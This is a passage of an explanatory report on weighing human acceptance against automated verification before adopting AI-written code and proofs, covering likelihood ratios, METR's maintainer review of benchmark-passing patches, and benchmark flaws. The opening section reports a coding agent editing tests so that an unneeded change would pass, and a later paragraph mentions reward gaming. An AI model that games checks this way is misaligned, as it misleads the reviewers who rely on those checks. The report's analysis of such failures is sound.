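# Human acceptance and automated verification as evidence for promoting AI-generated work

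## What is decided when AI-generated work is promoted

AI systems write program code, mathematical proofs, replies to patients and parts of other AI systems. Before any of this work is used, somebody has to decide whether to adopt it. They usually know whether people accepted the work and whether it passed automated checks. Both kinds of evidence are sometimes wrong, and they can conflict.

The simplest case is a bug fix. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026), published by Microsoft, describes one from October 2025. The .NET runtime, which runs programs for Microsoft's .NET platform, had a fault that made a certain lookup fail occasionally. Toub gave the problem to GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent with a guess at the cause. The agent confirmed the guess, wrote a fix, added a test to catch the fault if it returned, and opened a pull request, a proposed code change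 submitted for review before merging. Toub then had to decide whether to accept it. The review took about ten minutes, most of it spent on two points of tidiness, and the fix was merged.

Toub received another pull request from the same agent that day. It made .NET treat certain odd regular expressions (patterns for searching text) as errors, as an open issue had proposed. The agent had edited some of the tests to get them to pass, so on test results alone this change looked as good as the first. When Toub read those edits, he saw that the old tests recorded a deliberate design decision and that there was no bug to fix, so he closed both the pull request and the issue.

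In both cases, Toub was deciding on promotion, which means moving a piece of AI-generated work from candidate to use. Releasing a new version of a model, sending a drafted message and storing a procedure for reuse are also promotion. Human acceptance is a person's explicit decision to take or refuse the work. Automated verification is a check that a program runs, with no person deciding the result. Either can let bad work through, which is a false pass, or turn good work away, which is a false rejection. The edited tests gave the regular-expression change a false pass, which the reviewer caught.

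### Checks and human signals

Tests run the work on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A pass is therefore evidence about those inputs, and only if the expected results are right. Toub warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat existing faulty behaviour as correct, so a later, proper fix will fail them.

Static analysis checks code, without running it, for patterns that tend to cause problems. Developers sometimes merge code despite its warnings. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied. Many of the merged changes added new warnings from Pylint, a general analyser for Python, often while removing old ones. Bandit, a security analyser, flagged some of the merged changes, with no visible discussion of its findings. Reviewers may have judged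 the warnings harmless or never looked at them, and it is impossible to tell which from a merge record.

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A pass is close to conclusive evidence that the theorem as written has been proved, but the checker cannot establish whether that theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. A grading model is an AI model that reads the work and gives a verdict. This also counts as automated verification, since no person decides the result, but it is far less conclusive because the verdict is a judgment that can be wrong.

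Human signals differ just as much. End users who accept the work know what they wanted and whether they seem to have got it, but may be unable to spot a hidden defect. An expert reviewer can apply knowledge that no test contains, as Toub did. A user reaction is behaviour that only suggests a decision, such as keeping an AI-written edit. It is weaker evidence than either of the others, because people keep edits they never read as well as edits that are right.

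### How much a signal weighs

The weight of a signal is its likelihood ratio: how often the signal appears for good work, divided by how often it appears for bad work. If a check passes 90% of good work and 90% of bad work, the ratio is 1 and a pass carries no information, however demanding the check may look. The ratio acts on the odds, which are the chance that the work is good divided by the chance that it is bad. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the relation from Bayes' theorem:

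odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 bug fixes, of which 1,400 are good and 600 are bad. The tests pass 95% of the good fixes and 40% of the bad ones, which leaves 1,330 good and 240 bad. A fix that passes the tests has a 15.3% chance of being bad. A reviewer then checks the fixes that passed and accepts 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 931 good and 48 bad, so an accepted fix has a 4.9% chance of being bad.

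The odds that a fix is good start at 2.33 to 1. A test pass multiplies them by 95/40, about 2.4, raising them to 5.5 to 1. The reviewer's acceptance then multiplies them by 70/20, or 3.5, raising them to 19.4 to 1. The reviewer's acceptance is stronger evidence than the test pass, even though this reviewer rejects far more good work than the tests do, because the reviewer accepts bad work half as often as the tests pass it.

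The reviewer refuses 30% of the good fixes and 80% of the bad ones, or 399 good fixes and 192 bad ones. Treating each refusal as proof of a defect would therefore be wrong about two thirds of the time.

Real ratios are harder to obtain, since nobody knows for certain which work is good when the decision is made. For a single machine-written test, *CVeDRL* (2026) models the ratio using the probability *p* that correct code passes the test, which depends on the test's expected answer being valid, and the probability *r* that the test exercises the faulty part of a bad program. Correct code then passes with probability *p* and faulty code with probability 1 − *pr*. The ratio is *p*/(1 − *pr*), so a pass raises confidence only when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). The invented tests above fit *p* = 0.95 and *r* of about 0.63. With *p* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5, the ratio drops below 1, and passing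 the test is weak evidence that the code is wrong.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on code patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Of 14,446 patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 18.6% failed a stronger set. AI reviewers that could read and run the code then judged 90 test-passing patches, 35 correct and 55 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at its high effort setting accepted 33 of the correct patches and 25 of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate was therefore about 2.1 times as high for correct patches as for wrong ones, enough to cut the share of wrong patches in a typical stream from 16.7% before review to 8.8% among those accepted. The true ratio may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the stronger test may check for something the original issue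 didn't specify.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports much worse results for ten models, each of which judged correct and wrong implementations of the same requests. Seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. No model's acceptance rate for correct code exceeded its rate for wrong code by more than 15 percentage points, so the lenient models accepted correct code at most 1.2 times as often as wrong code. Both studies included Claude Opus 5.5, so most of the difference between their results must come from the code under review, the instructions and the information supplied. A ratio measured on one stream of work therefore may not hold for another, and it can also change on the same stream. If developers train a system on a check, the system may learn to pass it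 without doing what the check was meant to measure (reward gaming), and bad work then passes more often.

### The promotion rule

How small the chance of bad work has to be depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of promoting work that turns out good, *L* the loss from promoting work that turns out bad, and *p* from here on the chance that it is bad. Promotion then yields (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, and leaving the work unused yields nothing. Promotion is the better choice when

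*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

or, in the language of odds, when the odds that the work is good exceed *L*/*B*. Doubling the possible loss doubles the odds that the evidence has to supply.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014), the rule is that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm. In the paper's survey of 41 respondents, nearly all practising physicians, fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, as the rule predicts. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and regret fitted the answers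 better than calculation alone, even though the case descriptions gave respondents the calculated threshold.

Applied to the invented bug fixes, the rule gives these decisions:

| Evidence in hand | Chance the fix is bad | *L* = 5*B* (limit 16.7%) | *L* = 10*B* (limit 9.1%) | *L* = 100*B* (limit 1.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | hold | hold | hold |
| Tests pass | 15.3% | promote | hold | hold |
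| Tests pass and reviewer accepts | 4.9% | promote | promote | hold |

When the harm from a bad fix is five times the benefit of a good one, passing the tests is enough evidence to promote a fix. When the harm is ten times the benefit, the reviewer must also accept the fix. When it is a hundred times the benefit, passing the tests and being accepted are not enough together, because the odds that the fix is good are then 19.4 to 1, about a fifth of the required 100 to 1.

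At *L* = 5*B*, the tests are enough to make promoting a fix better than discarding it, but a review might still be worthwhile. Over 1,570 fixes, review would stop 192 bad ones, saving 960*B*, and reject 399 good ones, losing 399*B*. The net gain is 561*B*, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than about a third of *B* per fix. The rule also relies on averages, so an organisation that a single large loss could ruin has reason to require more evidence than the formula implies.

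Few organisations could put a figure on *B* or *L*, but they can usually rank changes by risk level, meaning how much harm a false pass could do given its severity, its reach and how easy it is to undo. Meta ranks code changes in roughly this way when it approves low-risk ones automatically. Individual reviewers seem to do something similar. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had already passed automated tests. Their willingness was low for login and security code and for complex features, and lower still if an AI system had written the change. They were also less willing to accept AI-written changes for routine work, where the code's origin does not alter how much harm a mistake would do. If the respondents were following anything like the rule, they were using a higher estimate of *p* for AI-written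 changes.

### Independent evidence

Another reviewer as good as the first would multiply the odds by 3.5 only if that reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to those of the tests and earlier reviewers. Two such reviewers would raise the odds to about 240, making up the shortfall at *L* = 100*B*.

Suppose a reviewer approves every fix that passes the tests, because it passed. This reviewer accepts all 1,330 good fixes that passed and all 240 bad ones. The ratio is 1, the chance of a bad fix stays at 15.3%, and the record shows two approvals of work that only the tests have checked. Something close to this may be common. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written pull requests that touched build files, the instructions for assembling a program. Developers merged 61.4% of them, in most cases immediately after the automated checks passed and with no changes from a human reviewer. The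 timing makes those acceptances poor evidence beyond the checks themselves, though it does not prove that nobody looked, since a small change can be read quickly.

Overlapping errors can do harm even when one check does not simply copy the other. Suppose the invented reviewer still accepts 70% of all good fixes and 20% of all bad ones, but the 120 bad fixes accepted are all among the 240 that fooled the tests, perhaps because both checks miss the same kind of rare input. Then 931 good fixes and 120 bad ones pass both checks, so the chance that an accepted fix is bad is 11.4% instead of 4.9%. At *L* = 10*B* the fix no longer qualifies. Nobody could work this out from the two separate error rates. The decision depends on how often reviewers accept bad work that has already passed the tests. A study by the research group METR is especially useful here because maintainers reviewed code that had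 already passed tests.

AI systems that check AI work are especially likely to miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when a model writes code and a model of the same family reviews it without a separate statement of what the code should do, the share of faults that both miss approaches the share that either would miss alone. Asking the same model again helps little. Aksu shows that checks that reuse the same signal have ratios that shrink towards 1, and that with a correlation of only 0.1 between voters, the vote of a thousand-member committee is no steadier than that of about ten independent members.

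The overlap often begins when an AI agent misreads the task. It bases both its code and its tests on the same misunderstanding, so the code and tests agree. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that having a second agent write the tests removes the problem only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation by reading its code, tests or reasoning. Even then, the two agents may share blind spots from common training data. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) counted such cases in finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to compute stresses and deformations. Among completed submissions that failed the evaluation, it found 71 (28.5%) in which the program and the reference calculations meant to check it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption.

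Cuadron and Gupta likewise found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake, but that an outside signal helped. They gave agents chains of twenty requests, each of which built on the code from the last. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

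Independent evidence does not share its errors with the evidence already in hand or with the system that made the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists static analysers, proof checkers, and fuzzers (which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs and detect crashes) as sources of such evidence. All of them check the code against something other than the expectations of the model that wrote it. Developers appear to want their own judgment to be independent too. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put independent reasoning above tests or explanations among the things they need before approving AI-written changes. These are self-reports, and they are in some tension with merges made as soon as the checks pass.

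That gap can be wide in hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a dose before the first nurse gives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse had already told or shown the second what to expect, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order. The equivalent for a code reviewer would be to start from the bug report and decide what a correct fix must do before looking at the agent's explanation or test results.

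### Making the possible loss smaller

The other way to satisfy the rule is to reduce *L*, usually through staged release, which means putting the work into use for a few users first, with monitoring and a way to reverse it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bad fix would cause a loss of 100*B* if it reached everyone. The team releases it to 5% of users, and monitoring catches nine bad fixes out of ten before the release widens. A bad fix then causes a loss of 5*B* in the first stage and, in the one case in ten that monitoring misses, another 95*B* afterwards, so the expected loss is 14.5*B*. The rule now requires odds of 14.5, and the 19.4 from the tests and the reviewer is enough.

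Nearly all of the saving comes from the monitoring. If it caught nothing, the expected loss would still be 100*B*, only later. The first stage isn't worth running on its own, because it reduces the benefit and the loss by the same factor and leaves their ratio at 100. The team runs it for the information it provides. Ignoring false alarms, good work always passes the first stage without an alarm, while bad work does so one time in ten. A first stage with no alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds that the work is good to 194, well above the 100 needed for full release.

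Limiting permissions can also reduce the loss from a faulty change. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) lists permission limits, logging, tests and human approval among the safeguards that coding agents require. A change without access to customer data can't leak it, and a log helps engineers find what they have to undo.

A mistake can be undone only if somebody notices it. In Microsoft's record, developers later reverted 3 of the 535 merged pull requests from the coding agent (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of all other merged changes. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but it excludes faults that nobody has found yet. Some mistakes also cannot be fully undone after they are noticed. If a doctor sends a patient the wrong advice, the patient may act on it before a correction arrives.

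## Maintainers' review of code that had already passed its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often experts would refuse AI-written code that has passed its tests, which a team needs to know before relying on tests to decide what to merge. Four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches to their own projects. Of these, 265 had passed an automated grader. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for how often they refuse good human code.

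### SWE-bench Verified and its grader

The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a reported fault or a request) that a developer has since resolved. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour each.

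The grader runs tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the original developer's fix is in place, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that a patch hasn't broken something else. A patch has to pass them all. But *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the grader runs only the test files that the original developer changed. A patch can therefore break a function that those files don't cover and still pass.

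When OpenAI built the benchmark, it guarded against false rejections more carefully than against false passes. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue was clear enough to work from and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers could comment that the tests were too easy to pass, but they had no scale for rating this.

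### How the review worked

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. According to figures from the developer Simon Willison, their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks (44 from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest). METR took the patches from existing runs of the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. Five models produced them: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers received 265 patches that had passed the grader, between 30 and 63 per model. METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the grader, and METR tested that assumption with another 31 patches that had failed.

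The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub, much as they would an ordinary pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. If they requested changes, they gave the main reason. They also estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch. This precaution matters because *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that developers were reluctant to accept AI-written changes, with no evidence that experience made a difference. The concealment was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had merged years earlier or recognise patterns typical of AI-written code.

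The review also differed from normal practice in other ways. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, which favoured the AI patches. The maintainers also had no working test tools, because the old versions of the code no longer ran in the projects' automated systems. They knew only that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, and this may have made them more thorough than busy volunteers.

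### How many patches the maintainers accepted

The grader's scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. After METR adjusted for the human baseline, the difference was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of the average model's patches passed the grader, and about 23% passed both the grader and the maintainers' review. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the grader, compared with 68% of the human patches they reviewed.

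The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure rests on 19 tasks and a single maintainer, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter reviewer. Familiarity with the tasks doesn't seem to have affected the results. The maintainers reviewed patches from different models for the same issue, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient as they went on.

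### The human baseline and the noise in expert judgment

METR mixed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged in with the AI patches. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these fixes and asked for changes to the rest.

Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because standards change and the maintainers lacked the test results and some of the context that the original reviewers had. But the maintainers thought the human patches were, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable. They seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly over small remaining changes, which competent reviewers can differ on whether to request.

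To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of patches maintainers would have accepted if every one had been as good as the merged human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

The adjustment depends on an assumption about false passes, which a little algebra brings out. Let *s* be the share of good patches that reviewers accept, *f* the share of bad patches that they accept, and *q* the share of patches that are good. The overall acceptance rate *a* is then *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*), so

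*q* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

METR's division gives the same answer as this formula when *f* is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad patch. In that case, 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests are good, with *a* at 39% and *s* at 68%. If maintainers accept 20% of bad patches, as the invented reviewer of the bug fixes does, the share of good ones falls to 40%. METR could not measure *f* because it used the maintainers' decisions as its standard of quality. Its figure of "roughly half" lies between these two estimates.

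The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the resulting uncertainty. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the adjusted gap between grader and maintainers would vary from about 16 to about 30 points. A gap of some size is therefore well supported, but the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than its standard error suggests.

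Noise can't account for the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion, so it is less sensitive to disagreements over finishing touches. The models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them.

Other researchers have found experts just as inconsistent. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Raters judging pull requests for *VeeReview* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although the study had required at least 0.61. People agree much more when the question is narrow. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*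 (2026), two raters agreed on 141 of 150 judgments about whether automated checks correctly expressed a project's written rules.

A team deciding whether to promote a patch that passed its tests can treat one maintainer's refusal as useful but fallible evidence of a fault. By the figures above, between a fifth and a third of the refusals in METR's study would have been false rejections. A false rejection does fairly little harm in ordinary code review, where a refusal is usually a request for changes and leads to another round of work. It would do more harm in a process that discarded whatever the reviewer didn't accept.

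### Why the maintainers refused patches that had passed

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. The most serious was that the patch failed at its core function, because it contained bugs or didn't resolve the issue. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. A few refusals had no recorded category.

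The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches past the grader than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more that passed without doing what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 then gained little in overall acceptance, and more of its patches passed the tests but failed the maintainers' review on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, although 61 of its patches passed the grader, about the same as Claude Opus 4 with 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63.

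Tests exist to catch failures of core function and damage to other code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) traces these defects to two weaknesses in the benchmark. Some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that only looks right. SWE-ABS writes new tests for the code that was never run, then has a model invent plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 19.8%.

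Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Before counting the rejected patches, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required a detail specific to the original fix. They revised or removed those tests, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be sound. Even if all of them are wrong, the defect rate is about a fifth, well below the 61% of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers refused. The comparison is rough because the patches and models differ, but it suggests that many refusals were for problems that no functional test would have caught.

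An earlier and much smaller METR study gives a more detailed picture of those things. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the original developers had written. METR's staff then examined 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They recorded these faults:

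| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality faults | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that a patch's core function worked, but it had a likelihood ratio near 1 for documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests, so it was little evidence of their quality. Four passing patches are too few to establish any of the percentages, but tests of behaviour are unlikely to reveal whether documentation is complete. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

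How much these faults matter depends on the project. If every patch that a maintainer would send back counts as bad, the odds that a test-passing patch was good were between 0.7 and 1.4 to 1. Under the promotion rule, a team can then merge on tests alone only where the loss from a bad patch is no more than about the benefit from a good one. But clumsy code causes a different loss from broken code. It does its harm later, when developers struggle with it, and may never do any in a small or short-lived program. METR notes that the two projects in its earlier study have very high standards because hundreds of people contribute to them. A team with lower standards could reasonably merge some of the patches that these maintainers refused for quality, though not the ones that didn't work.

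### Good patches that the grader turns away

METR's comparison also assumes that the grader never rejects a patch that a maintainer would accept. To test this, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). METR's results barely changed when it recalculated them with that rate of false rejection. But the patches were left over from a pilot and a second check, so they weren't a random sample, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

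OpenAI found far more trouble with the same tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails at once.
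- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue never mentioned. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that resolved three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI picked tasks that its model tended to fail, and flawed tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% a year earlier.

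The audit and METR's one case in 27 conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a patch that works, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge a patch that the tests had rejected. If a working but badly written patch fails an over-strict test, it counts against the tests in OpenAI's audit but not in METR's check. The grader therefore probably measures whether a patch works less accurately than METR's figure suggests. Over-strict tests still can't explain why maintainers refused so many patches that passed.

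OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact details of the tasks when prompted. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included, from memory, the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

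A remembered fix can be good code, so this kind of leak need not make a particular patch worse. But it undermines the common inference that a model with a high benchmark pass rate needs less supervision on new work. A team that relaxed its reviews for that reason would be relying partly on the model's memory of old fixes, which does not help with a fault that nobody has fixed before.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while an AI-assisted review of the same tasks put the figure at 4.1%. The best models'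 scores on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before the audit. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on the page for its own runs of that benchmark.

### The trend and newer models

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. Since METR took its patches, Epoch AI has also improved the software it uses to run the models, which raised scores significantly.

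The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and both companies have released much stronger ones since. Whether the gap has closed depends partly on the trend, which is hard to judge from METR's data. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 this could easily be chance. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the grader's scores.

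Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much bolder conclusion from the same five models, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared three ways of fitting the maintainers' acceptance rates: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It left out one model at a time and predicted its rate from the rest. The flat line had the smallest error (0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rise). But the flat line also beat the step that the author could see in the chart. With only five points, a simpler fit tends to have a smaller error because it has fewer values to estimate, whether or not the rates have changed.

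Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that METR's sample mixed flagship models with cheaper ones and ended just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear advance. When the post appeared, nobody had measured merge decisions for those models as carefully.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the grader's verdicts and about 8 minutes by the maintainers'. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks even a tenfold shortfall would disappear quickly because capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap would take 8 to 17 months to make up. This estimate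 holds only if mergeable code improves as fast as test-passing code, and METR's trend is too noisy to show whether it does.

Newer benchmarks are meant to grade code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than twenty maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. Tests and other programs check for some of these faults, and a grading model judges the rest. A patch with any disqualifying fault scores zero. In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so the patch would pass an ordinary test, but if anyone later changes where the function sends its text, the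 first line will go to the new place and the rest will not. This fault is on the maintainer's list of reasons to refuse the patch.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be treated as a continuation of METR's trend, because Cognition deliberately chose difficult tasks and no maintainer reviewed the individual patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0.

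Some of the maintainers' standards can be checked without a grading model, which leaves reviewers less to disagree about. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* turned projects' written rules for contributors into 823 automated checks, and estimates that about 87% of the checks express their rule correctly.

### Merges in ordinary projects

Developers accept AI-written code more readily in everyday work than METR's maintainers did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that developers had merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. Those developers could ask for revisions before merging, and many of their projects presumably set a lower standard than scikit-learn does. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes some unmerged pull requests to workflow and timing, so a failure to merge doesn't always mean the code was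 bad. Merge rates on GitHub therefore reflect judgments of quality along with other factors that METR's controlled review largely avoided.

Fixes made after a merge give some idea of how often human reviewers accept faulty code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and found that the odds of a later corrective fix were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest, so a more attentive reviewer might not have done much better.

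*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged AI-written changes that were meant to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Twenty-eight of the changes came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence of a speed-up. FrontierCode guards against this by running an agent's new tests on the original code and requiring them to fail. Any project could run this check before a reviewer looks at the change.

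## Machine-checked proofs and research results that no program can check

A machine-checked proof covers all cases at once, unlike tests, which cover only chosen inputs. For example, a proof checker can confirm a theorem about every whole number without trying any of them. Machine-checked proof is the strongest form of automated verification, and mathematicians now rely on it for AI-generated results they haven't read.

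### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof, all of which rest on a few basic rules. Lean builds the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) from zero and the operation of adding one. Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, Lean applies the second rule twice and the first rule once. A proof can establish a claim about all natural numbers by showing that it holds for zero and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

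Nobody writes out a long proof at this level of detail. The author supplies larger steps, and Lean's automation fills in the rest, sometimes with elaborate search programs that may contain bugs. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each step of the completed proof against the basic rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A user therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the automation or the AI model that wrote the proof. Specialists can read the whole kernel, and programmers have written separate versions that can recheck the same proof. An author could still cheat by adding a convenient assumption or leaving a gap, but a reader can quickly rule this out because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem.

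A pass from Lean is fully independent evidence, because any errors in Lean's kernel are unrelated to the model's errors. A failure is much weaker evidence, because Lean rejects a correct argument if the author has left out a detail, and most correct mathematics has never had a Lean proof.

### A disproof that an expert believed without reading it

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known open problem about linear programming. Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under constraints such as limited materials. The permitted solutions form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides called facets. The simplex method, a standard way of solving these problems, moves from corner to corner along the polyhedron's edges, so it may need many moves if some corners are many edges apart. The diameter of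 a polyhedron is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other, which is three for a cube.

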